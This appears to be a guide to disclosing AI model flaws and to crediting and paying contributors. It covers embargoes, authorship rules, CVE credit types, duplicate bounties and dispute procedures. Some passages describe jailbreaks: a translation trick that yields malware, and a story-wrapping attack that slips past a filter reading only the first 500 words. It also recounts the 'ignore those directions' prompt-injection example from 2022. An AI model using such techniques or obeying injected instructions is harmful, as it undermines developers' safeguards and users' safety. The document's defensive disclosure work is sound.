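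A fixed publication deadline gives the developer time to fix a flaw and a reason to do so promptly. Without one, a reporter may wait indefinitely. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who told several companies that an invisible change to a text could disrupt their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. The main objection is that retraining and testing a model may take longer than 90 days, so the deadline may pass while the attack still works. There seems to be no good evidence on how long the deadline should be for AI flaws, and 90 days is mainly a familiar starting point.

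Open-ended secrecy makes more sense when no full remedy exists and the possible harm is extreme. A developer can fairly argue that publishing a technique for extracting biological weapons advice would help attackers and give users nothing they could act on. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, since people who have already downloaded a copy may never replace it. But secrecy leaves the developer to decide, without outside pressure, when it has done enough. Other developers may remain unaware that their models have the same weakness, and an attacker may find it independently.

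Much of this disagreement goes away if a project decides separately when to publish and what to publish. It can set a firm date for revealing that a flaw exists, which models it affects and whether the developer has reduced it. It can release the working prompts later, or never. For most attacks, a 90-day deadline with one justified extension allowed seems a reasonable default.

### Credit for a secret finding

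A contributor has trouble claiming credit for a finding that she can't show anyone. If another researcher publishes the same attack during the embargo, most readers will assume that he found it first. The developer may also say nothing publicly. OpenAI offers credit in its published advisories, release notes and list of CVEs, but it generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers, so there may be no public notice to credit a contributor who finds one. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that vendors sometimes reject a report and then quietly fix the problem.

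A cryptographic hash can partly protect her claim. The contributor adds a long random string to her report and runs the whole text through a standard program, which produces a short code. She publishes the code on a dated public page and keeps the report private. After the embargo she releases the report and the string, and anyone can run the program and get the same code. In practice, nobody can recover the report from the code, and the random string prevents people from testing guesses about the report's contents.

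The hash shows that the text existed by that date, but not that she wrote it or that the attack worked. If she announced that the hash refers to a flaw in a particular company's model, she would reveal that the flaw exists, which Anthropic asks reporters not to do. She could publish the hash without explanation or give it to the project's maintainers.

If the details have to stay secret permanently, the project can still use the deadline to publish a short entry listing the contributor's chosen name, the date of the report, the general type of flaw and the result of the maintainers' checks. Readers would have to trust the maintainers, but the contributor would have something to cite.

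### Material that is illegal to hold

Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material may be a crime even when the only purpose is to report it, and the law may treat AI-generated images the same way. Only one of the 12 reporting systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues gave guidance on this. A project should never invite contributors to test whether a model will produce such material, because a successful test could itself be an offence. The project should get legal advice before its first submission arrives.

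Someone who comes across this material by accident should stop the test. She shouldn't take screenshots, try to reproduce the result or forward it to a colleague for a second opinion. In the United States she can report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in Britain to the Internet Watch Foundation. The authority or a lawyer can tell her what to do with any copy already on her computer.

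Child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended that reporters send the evidence to the authorities, following their instructions, and send FLARE-AI a separate report without the sensitive material. Some wanted to remove free-text boxes from the FLARE-AI report, because a detailed description might itself be illegal. If a reporter answers yes to the question about this material, FLARE-AI blocks its standard submission and directs the reporter to the authorities.

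The project's record can contain the model's name and version, the date, the authority that received the report and any reference number. It should leave out the prompt, the output and any link to them. If the service gives each conversation an identifier, the contributor can ask the authority whether to pass it to the developer, which could then look up the conversation in its logs.

### Material too dangerous to publish

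Instructions for making a biological weapon may be legal to possess in some places, but a project still has good reason to keep as little of them as possible. The contributor should stop once she has enough evidence that the safeguards failed. She doesn't need to ask the model for missing steps or save many versions of the answer. Where possible, maintainers should test the same technique on a forbidden but less harmful request.

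The maintainers can record the model version, the settings, the success rate and a general description in their ordinary files. They should encrypt the prompt and the shortest sufficient extract of the output, name the few people who may open them, and set a date for deleting them. They should send both to the developer through its private safety channel. If the maintainers can't judge the danger, they can contact a government body with suitable experts, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and ask how to send the material before attaching anything.

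A project can later publish that a safeguard failed and how far the developer has fixed it. It may need to withhold even the general method if a reader could use it to rebuild the attack.

### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a community project confirms that Ines's translation trick gets working malware from models made by three companies. With her agreement, the project writes to all three on the same day through their private channels. It sends each company its own test results and, unless the project has accepted terms that forbid this, says that the trick also affects other developers. The project proposes a single publication date 90 days away and withholds half of the test prompts so it can use them to check the fixes.

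The table suggests how to proceed from there, and what to do with other kinds of flaw. The time limits are rules of thumb.

| Situation | Whom to tell | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies reply and start work | The three companies | The method, success rates and a sample of prompts on day 90 |
| One company finishes early | Ask it to delay its announcement, and warn the other two if it refuses | Keep the common date, unless the early announcement reveals the attack |
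| One company doesn't reply | Try another contact after a week, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC after two | Keep the common date |
| One company asks for more time | Tell the other two about the request | Allow one extension of up to 30 days if the company describes its progress and names a date |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, or somebody leaks it | All three companies and a coordinator, the same day | A warning and advice for users as soon as possible, without working prompts |
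| The attack still works on day 90 | The three companies, with the new test results | The existence of the flaw, the success rates before and after, and advice for users. Withhold prompts that could cause serious harm |
| The flaw needs no attacker, such as wrong medical advice | All three companies | Everything within about two weeks, or at once if people are coming to harm |
| The output could help someone cause mass casualties | The three companies' private safety channels and a suitable government body | A brief notice after expert review. Keep the method and the output secret |
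| The output may be child sexual abuse material | The authorities first, then a notice to the companies without the prompt or the output | Nothing without legal advice |

If one of the three models has open weights, the project should ask that model's developer how it plans to reach people who run older copies, and then decide whether to release any prompts.

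## Assigning credit and payment

After a project decides when to publish a finding, it must decide whom to credit and whom to pay. It can offer authorship, an acknowledgement, a named record, a place on a leaderboard or money, and contributors value these very differently.

### What each award is worth

Authorship matters most to academics, because universities and funders look at publication lists. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, an economist who had a question accepted calls himself "one very minor contributor". He won no prize, but he was glad to have his name on an important paper, which already had 91 citations. A security consultant with no academic career might gain little from being the 700th author.

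An acknowledgement thanks someone without making them responsible for the paper's conclusions. It suits a person who helped for an afternoon, but few employers will see it.

Unlike a long list of authors, a named record connects a person to a particular finding, as an entry in a vulnerability database can. It is probably most useful to people who look for flaws professionally, since a client can check what they found.

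Leaderboards show who contributes regularly. CAIS's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* ranks contributors by number of accepted questions and lets visitors filter the list by subject. A high rank could help someone apply to a private bounty where applicants are asked for a track record. But the count weights all accepted questions equally, so someone with ten minor questions ranks above someone with one excellent question.

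Payment helps almost everyone, especially people without a salary. Some employees can't accept it, though, and sanctions laws may prevent a project from paying others. A project should let people decline payment and still be credited, or be paid without being named.

### Two rules for authorship

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that type commands, awards points for contributions, and contributors with 6 points become eligible for co-authorship. A task earns 2 points once the maintainers merge it. An adapter, which lets users run another dataset through Terminal-Bench, earns 6. Engineering work earns between 1 and 6. The project's leaders will also consider anyone who has spent at least 15 hours on the project for co-authorship. They decide the final author list and its order, taking into account points and less tangible contributions. People with fewer than 6 points may get an acknowledgement.

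For Humanity's Last Exam, CAIS offered optional co-authorship to anyone with at least one accepted question, and a higher place in the author list to those with more. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $250,000 in each group.

Suppose three people each do similar work for both projects. Ruth writes one outstanding test item, and Omar writes four decent ones. Lena writes none but spends 40 hours repairing the software that runs the test, and Terminal-Bench's leaders give her 6 points for the repairs.

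| Contributor | Terminal-Bench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 points and perhaps an acknowledgement | Co-authorship, plus $5,000 if the organisers rank her question in the top 50 |
| Omar | 8 points, so eligible for co-authorship | Co-authorship above Ruth, plus up to $2,000 if all four questions are among the next 500 |
| Lena | 6 points, so eligible for co-authorship | Nothing under the published offer |

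Terminal-Bench's rule encourages maintenance, which goes uncredited when a project only counts questions. It also gives someone with two merged tasks a strong reason to finish a third, but much less reason to write a fourth. An adapter earns as much as three tasks, but only after the contributor runs experiments to check that it matches the original. The basic points don't reward an excellent task more than an acceptable one, so any extra credit for excellence depends on the leaders' discretion.

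That discretion can correct an unfair result, but it leaves contributors unsure what they will receive. Terminal-Bench invites people who think they have done enough to contact a leader, which probably favours confident people. The leaders could reduce this problem by publishing everyone's points, with reasons for any extra ones, before settling the order.

The exam's rule brings in far more people, because one good question is enough. Phan and colleagues report nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries. Ranking people by accepted questions gives them a reason to turn one idea into several similar questions, although CAIS said it might consider novelty when awarding prizes. During audits, the organisers also treated a low acceptance rate as a warning sign and checked those authors' questions for problems, which gave some protection against bulk submission.

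The large prizes reward exceptional work, but they also make large sums depend on small differences in judgement. The prize for the 50th question was $4,500 more than the prize for the 51st. Large prizes also make it more tempting to keep rewording a question until the models fail it. A project could pay half of each prize on acceptance and the other half after an independent expert has worked out the same answer.

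### How the exam's authors appear in print

Phan and colleagues divide the preprint's authors into four groups. The organising team comes first, with four joint first authors and three senior authors. The dataset contributors come next, in order of their accepted questions, followed by the late contributors and then the auditors, who did their work at Scale AI. The organisers contacted everyone whose question made them eligible for co-authorship, and many chose to remain anonymous.

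The organisers built a second private test set from questions that the late contributors submitted after the first release. People whose questions went into the first private set could also become authors and win prizes. A project can therefore give full credit for secret test items, as long as it tells contributors that readers won't be able to see which questions they wrote.

The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, has three group authors: the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Individual names appear at the end, with the auditors now listed under Scale AI and the late contributors under the consortium. A separate statement lists the four people who led the project and the three who supervised it.

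Group authorship stops readers from giving all the credit to the person whose name comes first. But no individual's name appears in the usual citation, which may matter to a junior researcher who spent a year on the work. Readers can also no longer tell the consortium's original question-writers from its late ones. The *Nature* statement also covers people who refined the dataset or assisted with evaluations, so Lena might have become an author after all. Someone whose only question was removed during cleaning could qualify too, because the statement requires an accepted question in just one version of the dataset.

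### People with the same name

The preprint's list of auditors has 68 entries but only 62 different names. Hubert Yang appears three times, and Ethan Luo, Jason Luo, Ashley Zhang and Alan Zhou appear twice each. The *Nature* version lists each name once, and neither version explains the repetition. The repeats seem more likely to be copying mistakes than different people with the same name, but if they are different people, the *Nature* version leaves out as many as six auditors.

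Three other names, Vincent Cheng, Jay Paek and Ryan Yang, appear in the preprint among both the auditors and the question writers. In *Nature* they appear only under Scale AI. The new list therefore either omits these three people's credit for writing questions or, if the question writers were different people with the same names, omits three authors. The organizers also need to know which is true, because auditors shouldn't check questions they wrote.

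A persistent identifier solves most problems with contributors' names. ORCID, a nonprofit, gives each researcher who registers a 16-character code that stays the same when the person changes name or employer. Two Joshua Robinsons wrote questions for the exam, and the *Nature* version distinguishes them only by their institutions, which could change. Identifiers also help with formatting errors. "Andrew Favre D.O." in the preprint became "D. O. Andrew Favre" in *Nature*, apparently because someone mistook a medical degree for initials.

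Projects should collect identifiers when people submit, because tracing a thousand contributors a year later is tedious. Contributors without an ORCID iD can use a stable account on the project's own site. Matching identifiers show that two entries came from the same account, but not that the account's owner did the work, and one person may hold several accounts.

### Three borrowed schemes

#### Journal authorship criteria

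ICMJE's *A. Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow. It treats authorship as both credit and responsibility for the published work. A journal's restatement, PAFMJ's *Authorship Criteria*, requires every author to meet all four of the committee's conditions. An author must have:

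1. contributed substantially to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. drafted the manuscript or critically revised its intellectual content
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to answer for the work.

Someone who writes one exam question has arguably helped to acquire data, which would meet the first condition. She probably hasn't revised the manuscript, and she can't answer for the 2,499 questions other people wrote. A strict reading would therefore move most of the exam's contributors into the acknowledgements, which would be accurate but would remove the reward that attracted many of them. A project could send the draft to everyone with an accepted item and allow two weeks for comments, so those who want authorship can earn it. The American Medical Writers Association's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions*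 explains that a large group may publish under a group name if the corresponding author identifies which members are authors and which are other contributors.

#### The CRediT roles

CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, describes what each person did using 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. A journal can also record whether someone had a leading, equal or supporting part.

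Under CRediT, Lena's repairs are clearly "software", and an expert who solves questions to check the answers does "validation". Writing a test item is harder to place, because "investigation", "resources" and "data curation" could all describe it. A project can add a "test item author" role. CRediT doesn't set a threshold for authorship. Its roles also describe a whole paper, so the project needs a separate credit line for each item to show readers who wrote item 412.

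#### CVE credit types

The CVE programme's format for vulnerability records works better for attacks and flaws. lmodel's *Enum*, a third-party guide to the format, lists ten types of credit. They are easier to understand with an example. Ines took her translation trick from a labmate, and the project reported it to three companies.

| Credit type | Role | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Identifies the flaw | The labmate who invented the trick |
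| Reporter | Notifies the vendor or the body that assigns CVE numbers | Ines, if the project credits her for bringing it the report |
| Analyst | Confirms the flaw or its severity | The maintainer who ran the prompt 100 times |
| Coordinator | Helps the parties respond together | The person who dealt with the three companies |
| Remediation developer | Prepares a fix | An engineer who retrained a model |
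| Remediation reviewer | Reviews the proposed fix | A colleague who examined the retraining plan |
| Remediation verifier | Tests the flaw or the fix | The maintainer who tried the withheld prompts |
| Tool | Helps to discover the flaw | A program that generated variants of the prompt |
| Sponsor | Supports the work | The funder that paid for the test runs |
| Other | Anything else | A linguist who checked the translations |

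CERT/CC's disclosure guide also separates the finder from the reporter. With that distinction, Ines could be credited for coming forward but not for the idea. The credit types in the CVE Project's *CVE Record Format* don't rank people or set out how to divide money, and none clearly fits the author of a test item. Anyone can propose changes to the format, though the programme's board has the final say. An AI project can use the types in its own records without anyone's approval.

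### Credit that disappears between databases

Even if a project collects contributors' names carefully, they can be lost when other databases copy its records. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week period and found that 46.9% included credits. WPScan, which tracks flaws in WordPress websites, included credits in all 342 of its records, while GitHub included them in none of its 570.

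GitHub asks reporters whether they accept credit and displays their names on its own web pages. Syed found 238 records whose GitHub page credited someone but whose CVE record did not. A user had reported the problem in January 2023, and GitHub replied that including credits would have doubled or tripled the work on that project. Syed also traced 43 records with credits into the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which has no field for credits, so none of the copies included them.

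Syed doesn't claim that anyone omitted the names deliberately. The Linux kernel's 416 records had no credits either, and kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that the field is optional and that many organisations leave it empty, partly because of the "squabbling" over whom to name. That is understandable, but contributors who never quarrelled lose their credit too. A project should keep its own permanent public page for each finding, include the names in any file it exports, and check the copies a month later.

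### Authors and reimplementers

For many evaluations, one group designs the questions and publishes a paper, and a volunteer later writes a new program to run them, as volunteers did for Inspect Evals. A project that names only the original authors gives the volunteer no credit for weeks of work, but naming only the volunteer may lead readers to think she designed the test.

A reimplemented evaluation needs only two credit lines. The first gives the original authors, their paper and the version of the dataset. The second gives the reimplementer and the exact version of her code. Anyone who publishes a score from that code should cite both, since an error could come from either. The original authors are responsible for wrong reference answers, and the reimplementer is responsible for any scoring bugs she introduced. If she also corrects some questions, the project should list the corrections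 under her name, so that nobody assumes the original authors approved them.

Terminal-Bench gives an adapter's author enough points for co-authorship, but its points table doesn't mention the dataset's creators. They still deserve a citation. If they also help compare the adapter with the original, it would be fair to give them engineering points.

### Recording AI tools

Medical journals don't accept AI systems as authors. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's policy adapted from the ICMJE recommendations, explains that AI tools can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity or originality of the work. Authors must disclose how they used AI. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the committee kept this principle when it gave AI its own section.

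CVE records may credit a tool. This is compatible with the journals' rule because a CVE credit doesn't make the tool answerable for anything. For the serious curl flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported in September 2026, a record could list Tong as the reporter and the company's OSS Scanner as the tool. Whether Tong was also the finder depends on how much she did. If the scanner identified the flaw without her guidance, leaving the finder field empty would be more honest.

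Most contributors now use AI, so a note that reads only "used AI" gives readers little information. A useful record includes the model and version, what the model did, and who checked the result. For test items, it should also include whether a model helped write the question or the answer. Companies that sell scanners benefit when their products appear in these records, so projects should keep tools off leaderboards meant for people.

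### Overlapping reports

Projects often have to decide whom to pay when several people report the same flaw. In a hypothetical case, a project pays $3,000 for a way to make a chatbot write malware. On Monday, Amara sends one working prompt that hides the request in a bedtime story. On Tuesday, Bram, unaware of her report, sends 20 film scripts that do the same, with complete logs. On Friday, Celia shows that the chatbot's safety filter reads only the first 500 words of a message, so any long introduction will get a request past it. The developer makes the filter read whole messages, and both attacks stop working. The maintainers conclude that all three reported the same flaw.

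| Rule | Amara | Bram | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to file | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal split | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-third reserved for the root cause | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Paying the first person to file is quick because a timestamp usually settles who that was. Scale AI and CAIS used this rule for duplicates in the bounty for errors in Humanity's Last Exam. It encourages early warnings, but also reports with little evidence, filed in a hurry to be first. Bram's evidence and Celia's explanation were more useful to the developer than Amara's single prompt, yet neither Bram nor Celia earned anything. A project can let contributors reserve their place with a short notice and then give them a week to supply the evidence. It should count only notices specific enough to identify the flaw, or people will reserve places for vague guesses.

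An equal split pays Bram for his independent work, but it also gives people a financial reason to create duplicates. If Amara persuaded a friend to send a reworded copy, there would be four reports worth $750 each, and the pair would collect $1,500 instead of $1,000. Requiring separate logs would not stop them, since the friend could run the prompt himself. Splitting works best among a small group of contributors the project already knows.

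Paying a share for finding the root cause gives Celia a reason to keep investigating after someone else has reported the flaw. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a cause. The developer could test Celia's explanation by changing the filter, but nobody can explain why many attacks on language models work. The project should pay this share only for an explanation that correctly predicts which changes will stop the attack. If nobody supplies one, the money can go to the person whose tests best show how far the flaw extends, in this case Bram.

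For most projects, the third rule seems best, provided the published terms set the shares in advance. The public record should name all three people, whatever each is paid, because adding a name takes almost no effort. It would list Amara and Bram as both finders and reporters, and Celia as an analyst.

A contributor may also suspect that a project is lying about already knowing of a flaw to avoid paying. For ordinary errors, the project can publish a list of open reports, as Scale AI and CAIS promised to do for the exam. A public list of unfixed jailbreaks would be dangerous, so the project can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each confidential report on the day it arrives. It can later show the contributor the older report to check against its hash.

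### Pseudonyms and consent to be named

Contributors may want public credit for some findings but not others. A researcher may be happy to be named beside a question about algebra but not beside a technique for extracting advice on nerve gas, because that could alarm her employer or attract criminals. Projects should therefore ask for consent separately for each finding, and ask how the name should appear. If someone doesn't answer, it is safer to leave the name out, because the project can add it later but can't remove it from copies other people have already made.

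The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam made authorship optional, but the terms of their error bounty gave Scale AI and CAIS an irrevocable right to publish the first and last name of anyone who submitted a report. They may never have used this right against anyone's wishes. Even so, a project can publicise its contributors well enough by asking for permission that they are free to refuse.

The best argument for crediting pseudonyms is that some people will otherwise report nothing, and even an alias can earn a reputation through years of accurate reports. The strongest objection is that a pseudonym can hide a conflict of interest. An employee of one AI company could publish attacks on a rival's models under an invented name, and even if all the findings were true, they could mislead readers about which company's models are safer.

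A pseudonym seems acceptable when maintainers have reproduced the flaw themselves, since the evidence doesn't depend on the contributor's honesty. The record can state that one named maintainer knows the contributor's identity and has checked for conflicts of interest. An author of a paper has to be available to answer for it, so a contributor who wants to stay anonymous can be acknowledged under her alias instead. The project should also give her a private code so that she can later prove the alias was hers.

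### Unpaid work

Many open projects would not exist without volunteers. Small nonprofits can't pay a thousand people, and payment brings tax forms, sanctions checks and arguments over amounts. Payment can also attract poor submissions, which is why curl's lead developer ended the project's bounty. Many contributors also get something they want, such as practice, authorship or the satisfaction of making an AI system safer.

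The strongest objection is that companies profit from this work while the people who do it risk earning nothing. If each question for Humanity's Last Exam took two hours to write and test, the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers took 26,000 hours. The $500,000 prize pool would come to about $19 an hour, but roughly 12,450 of those questions won no money. Economist Writing Every Day describes the pool as having seemed incredibly generous until Scale AI sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.8 billion a few months later. The exam can account for only a tiny part of that price, but the sale suggests that the company could have afforded to pay more people.

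Not paying contributors also affects who takes part. A professor can write questions during her working day, while a nurse in Accra may have to give up a shift. If the nurse declines, the project loses knowledge it needs, especially about harms in places where few of its staff have lived. ICMJE warns editors about a related practice, in which researchers use data from poorer countries but leave local colleagues off the author list.

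Whether a project should pay a contributor can reasonably depend on who decides that the work will happen. If the contributor chooses the subject, the hours and the deadline, credit or the chance of a prize may be enough. If the project assigns the work, such as solving 50 questions by Friday or checking a stranger's jailbreak, it should pay an agreed rate whether or not the results are useful. A project with no money can ask for volunteers, but the invitation should state the expected hours and exactly what credit they will earn.

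## Settling disputes over who found what

Contributors can disagree about the facts even when the rules on credit are clear. Two people may each believe they found an attack first, or a company may fix something it had told a contributor was not a flaw. A maintainer should start by working out what probably happened, because that determines what evidence to look for and what remedy is fair.

| What happened | Useful evidence | Usual remedy |
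|---|---|---|
| Two people found the same flaw independently | Each person's dated notes, logs and failed attempts | Name both, and pay under the published rule |
| One person reported a flaw privately and another made it public | The recipient's copy of the private report; the date of the publication | Record what each person did, with dates |
| The project closed a report as a duplicate or invalid, and the flaw later disappeared | The older report; the reason for the repair | Reopen the report, or show the contributor why the decision stands |
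| An insider copied someone's report | Access logs, payment records, mistakes that appear in both versions | Restore the finder's credit, recover the money and end the insider's access |
| An author list leaves someone out or gets a name wrong | Submission records, account identifiers, consent forms | Correct the list and add a dated note |

Mistakes in author lists are usually the easiest to settle. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could probably explain the repeated names in their list of auditors by checking their submission records and writing to a few people.

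### What bug hunters complain about

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, studied people who look for software flaws to earn bounties. They asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24.

Each of 16 difficulties got a score based on the ratings. If two difficulties score a and b, the chance that a hunter considers the first worse is a/(a + b). Slow or missing replies scored highest, at 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected, at 0.120. Duplicates scored 0.078, so a hunter would rate slow or missing replies as worse than duplicates about 62% of the time.

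Sixteen of the 24 bug hunters interviewed recalled disagreeing with a program's decision, usually about whether a bug counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight blamed managers for misunderstanding reports, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. These are the hunters' own accounts, and each hunter had time to discuss only some of the topics, so the counts don't show how common each problem is.

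Bounty platforms offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees were unhappy with the mediation and five were happy. Four considered it biased because the companies pay the platforms. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells unhappy reporters to continue the discussion on their original report and, if necessary, request mediation from HackerOne.

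Some of these disputes look easy to prevent. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that when a company added them to the original report, even without payment, it reassured them that their own report really was a duplicate.

### Who discovered prompt injection?

Three parties can claim some credit for identifying prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process.

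In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company Preamble says that it emailed OpenAI about the vulnerability on 3 May 2022 and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. In September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, demonstrated the attack on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 followed it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison credited Goodside with the examples, explained why they were a security problem and proposed the name "prompt injection".

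| Date in 2022 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble | Reported the problem privately to OpenAI |
| 4 and 19 May | Preamble | Sent more examples, then ideas for reducing the risk |
| 11 or 12 September | Riley Goodside | Demonstrated the attack publicly |
| 12 September | Simon Willison | Proposed the name |
| 22 or 23 September | Preamble | Made its private report public |

The dates are uncertain because the records conflict slightly. Willison wrote on 12 September that Goodside had posted "yesterday", but a copy of his article in AI Incident Database's *Report 2093* dates Goodside's post to 12 September. Time zones could explain this. Preamble dates its publication to 22 September, but in a comment dated 23 September under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), its researcher Jon Cefalu said it was happening "today". A one-day gap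 doesn't matter when the claims are four months apart, but it could decide who receives a bounty, so projects should record every submission in a single time zone.

Later writers divide the credit differently. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the public release. The Decoder wrote that Goodside was the first to become aware of the problem. PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article credits Cefalu with identifying and reporting it in May. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class That Reshaped the Industry* (2026) claims the "foundational discovery" for the company and credits Willison with the name.

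If Preamble's emails are genuine, they show that it knew about the attack by 3 May. OpenAI should have copies, so a reviewer could check them. The emails can't show that Preamble discovered the attack first, because someone else might have noticed it earlier and told nobody. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Goodside had seen the private report. Selvi's wording could suggest that Goodside released Cefalu's finding, when Goodside may well have found the attack himself.

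Preamble also wrote a preprint on the attack, and Willison added it to his post as "a very recent academic paper". To decide who published first, a reviewer would need to compare the dates when the preprint and Goodside's post went online. A fair record could avoid the word "discovered" and credit Preamble with the private report, Goodside with the public demonstration and Willison with the name.

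Claims made years after the work are harder to check. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) states that its research took place in 2022, which would make it one of the first studies of its kind. It also claims that its techniques influenced later work at OpenAI. Emails or files from 2022 could support the date, but the 2025 paper alone can't. The claim of influence needs separate evidence, such as a citation or a statement from the people at OpenAI who did the later work.

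### A bug that curl repaired but didn't count

A project can be right to reject a report even if it fixes the bug. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* describes a bug in how curl checked a website's certificate when the site's name began with a dot. Such names aren't valid in DNS, so an attack would have needed several unlikely conditions, including an attacker with local access. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but decided it was too minor for a CVE number.

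The curl team received the reporter's challenge on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked it for its reasons then and again on 28 May and 15 June, and Stenberg gave much the same answer each time. On 24 June, after 134 days, MITRE agreed with curl. The discussion of the original report was public, so outsiders could read both sides' arguments. A project in this position can still thank the reporter for finding a real bug.

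A repair to an AI model is harder to interpret, because an unrelated update can also stop an attack. A reviewer can ask the developer what it changed and why. If the reported prompt now fails but reworded versions still work, the developer may well have trained the model on the report. That would be a good reason to reopen a case the developer had closed as invalid.

### Theft at HackerOne

On 22 June 2022, a customer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne asked it to investigate a vulnerability report the customer had received outside the platform. The report resembled one already submitted through HackerOne. Researchers often find the same bug independently, but according to PortSwigger's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain*, the customer was suspicious of this report.

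A HackerOne employee who sorted incoming reports copied them and sent them to companies anonymously to claim further bounties. The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022) reports that the employee had access from 4 April to 23 June. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off that access in under 24 hours. According to Security Affairs, access logs showed that one employee had opened all the reports that customers believed had been resold. HackerOne also traced payments from a false account to the employee, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022).

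Access logs can be persuasive evidence. For illustration, suppose a platform has 50 employees, each of whom opens a random 10% of reports, and someone resells five reports. The chance that a particular innocent employee opened all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of the 50 did is about 1 in 2,000. But if all five reports came from one customer and one employee handled that customer's reports, that employee would have opened all five even if innocent. The payment records are therefore important as separate evidence.

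HackerOne fired the employee on 30 June and told customers which of their reports the employee had opened. The company said in a statement, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, that it had strengthened its defences and would decide whether to refer the matter for prosecution. Malwarebytes adds that the thefts were not believed to have affected other bounty decisions or led to attacks.

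Risky Biz News calls this the first case of insider theft that HackerOne disclosed, and says rumours of such theft had circulated for years without evidence. A project shouldn't act on a rumour, but it should keep records that let it test an accusation. It can log who opens each confidential report and when, and store the log where those people can't edit it. It can also forbid its staff to claim rewards for flaws they learn about at work.

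### Evidence of who had what, and when

The simplest evidence is a submission timestamped by the project's server. Because the project controls that server and may be a party to the dispute, it should immediately email the contributor a copy of the report with the timestamp.

The dates in a code repository's commit history can mislead, because Git normally takes them from the contributor's computer and the contributor can set them to almost anything. The time a commit reached GitHub or another outside service is better evidence. The history can also show how an idea developed, including failed versions that someone who copied the finished attack probably wouldn't have.

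A contributor whose report is under embargo can rely on a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a widely used hashing program, turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The text "abc", for example, always produces a code beginning with ba7816bf. Ines, the doctoral student in the earlier example, could use it like this:

1. On 1 June she writes her report on the translation trick and adds a random value of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.
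2. She runs SHA-256 on the file and emails the code to the maintainers, whose server records the date. She keeps the file private.
3. On 10 September she releases the file, including the random value. A maintainer runs SHA-256 on it and gets the code that Ines sent in June.

Without the random value, a rival could hash likely sentences, such as "The translation trick works", until one matched. The value has 16³² possibilities (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), which would take about 10¹⁹ years to try at a trillion guesses a second. She has to keep the file unchanged, because correcting even one spelling mistake produces a different code.

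The matching hash shows only that somebody had the report by 1 June, not who found the trick. Ines's labmate had already shown it to their group in the spring. Similarly, the HackerOne employee who stole reports could have produced a valid hash of each one.

A dishonest contributor could publish hashes of 50 different guesses and later reveal only the one that proved right. Maintainers can reduce this risk by asking contributors to reveal every guess they hashed, and by giving priority only to reports that contained working evidence when they were hashed.

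To judge originality, the reviewer has to look at how each person reached the result. She can ask for notes, failed prompts and messages to colleagues, and check whether both reports contain the same odd mistake. An honest person may have kept no notes, so missing notes are a reason to doubt a claim but not to accuse anyone of theft.

### A procedure for disputes

1. Freeze the record. Save the reports, logs, messages and version history before anyone can change them. Mark the public entry "credit under review" and hold any unpaid reward, but continue fixing the flaw and warning users.
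2. Hear both sides. Ask each person when and how they found the flaw, whom they told, and what they had seen of the other's work. Give them the same deadline, perhaps ten working days, and let each answer the other's account. Remove dangerous details before sharing it.
3. Appoint a reviewer without a stake. This excludes the person who made the original decision, anyone who works with either contributor, and whoever would have to pay. A small project can ask another project for a reviewer and return the favour.
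4. Decide by a rule published before the reports arrived. The reviewer should first write down what happened and then apply the rule. For ordinary credit, it is enough that one account is more likely than the other. An accusation of theft needs much stronger evidence, because it could end someone's career.
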